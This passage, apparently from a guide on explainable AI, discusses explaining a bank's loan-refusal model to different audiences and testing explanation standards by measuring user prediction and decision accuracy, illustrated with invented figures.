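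The regulator's question could matter most for the applicant, though she never asked it. Suppose the rule refuses 12 per cent of men and 18 per cent of women. The bank can check the loans it made before adopting the rule. Among borrowers the rule would have refused, 15 per cent of the men and 8 per cent of the women defaulted. If the bank can afford to lend wherever fewer than 10 per cent default, its justification holds for the men but not for the women. Perhaps many of the women had recently returned to work after having children, so a short time in their present job was a poor predictor of whether they would repay. The bank could count all the years a person has worked instead of the years in her present job.

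The applicant's explanation is still true, because owing 2,000 less would have got her the loan. Asking what would have happened had she been a man wouldn't help her either, since the model doesn't use sex and changing it on her record wouldn't change the result. She would get a faithful answer in the form she wanted without finding out that the rule was unfair to people like her.

The designer can therefore give each of the three people an explanation that meets their own standard, as long as all three explanations describe the same model. He can also check the explanations against each other. The officer's rule implies a limit of 16,000 for the applicant, which is 40 per cent of the 40,000 she earns, so if her explainer had given a limit of 14,000, at least one of the two explanations would have been wrong. When the regulator's question reveals a problem, the bank has to change the rule,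 because a different explanation won't fix it.

### Putting a standard to the test

The designer can test an elicited standard by seeing what users can do with explanations that meet it. If the adviser says she wants a rule so that she can predict future refusals, he asks her to predict the model's decisions on some new applications, gives her rules that explain other cases, and then asks her to predict a fresh set. If her accuracy rises only from 70 to 72 per cent while her rating of her own understanding rises from 3 to 6 out of 7, she feels much better informed but has learned very little. Either these rules are bad examples of what she asked for, or rules help her less than she thinks. He can find out which by trying counterfactuals on a similar group of advisers.

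The new applications should include some near the limits, because anyone can predict that the bank will approve a person with no debts, even without understanding the rule.

Buçinca and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on this test alone, since the kind of explanation people favour when they predict what an AI will do may not be the kind that helps them decide. If the user makes decisions with the model's advice, the designer should also measure how good those decisions are, separating the cases where the model is right from those where it is wrong. In the invented figures below, a clinician chooses between two diagnoses and the model is right 75 per cent of the time.

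| Explanation | Follows correct advice | Follows wrong advice | Her decisions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kind she prefers | 90% | 70% | 75% |
| The other kind | 85% | 40% | 79% |

With the kind of explanation she prefers, the user gets 75 per cent of cases right, which is no better than the model alone. She gets 67.5 per cent right by following good advice and 7.5 per cent by rejecting bad advice. With the other kind, she follows good advice slightly less often but catches twice as many mistakes. A survey of her satisfaction would have favoured the first kind.

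Kaur and colleagues' scrambled charts suggest another test. The designer mixes a few deliberately false explanations with the true ones, matched in form and length, and tells users beforehand. If the clinician accepts "with a clear X-ray" as readily as "with shadowing on the X-ray", her approval isn't evidence that an explanation is good. To test a justification, he could misstate the default rates, or give correct rates that don't support the conclusion. He should run the test in a simulation, not on decisions about real patients or customers.

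The designer doesn't always have to abandon a standard that fails these tests. Buçinca and colleagues cite work by Green and Chen in which people made the best decisions when they had to commit to a preliminary answer before seeing the computer's. A clinician who has written down "pneumonia" has more reason to examine an explanation for a diagnosis of embolism. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) proposes pairing explanations to reduce the risk that users misread them. For example, the people judging plates of food could have seen both their list of ingredients and the similar plates.

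If users still make worse decisions with the explanations they prefer, the designer's choice should depend on who their mistakes affect. Someone solving a Sudoku can have whatever kind of explanation she enjoys, since her mistakes affect only her. A clinician's mistakes can harm her patients, so the designer should make the more helpful kind the default, show her the test results, and let her switch with one click to the kind she prefers.
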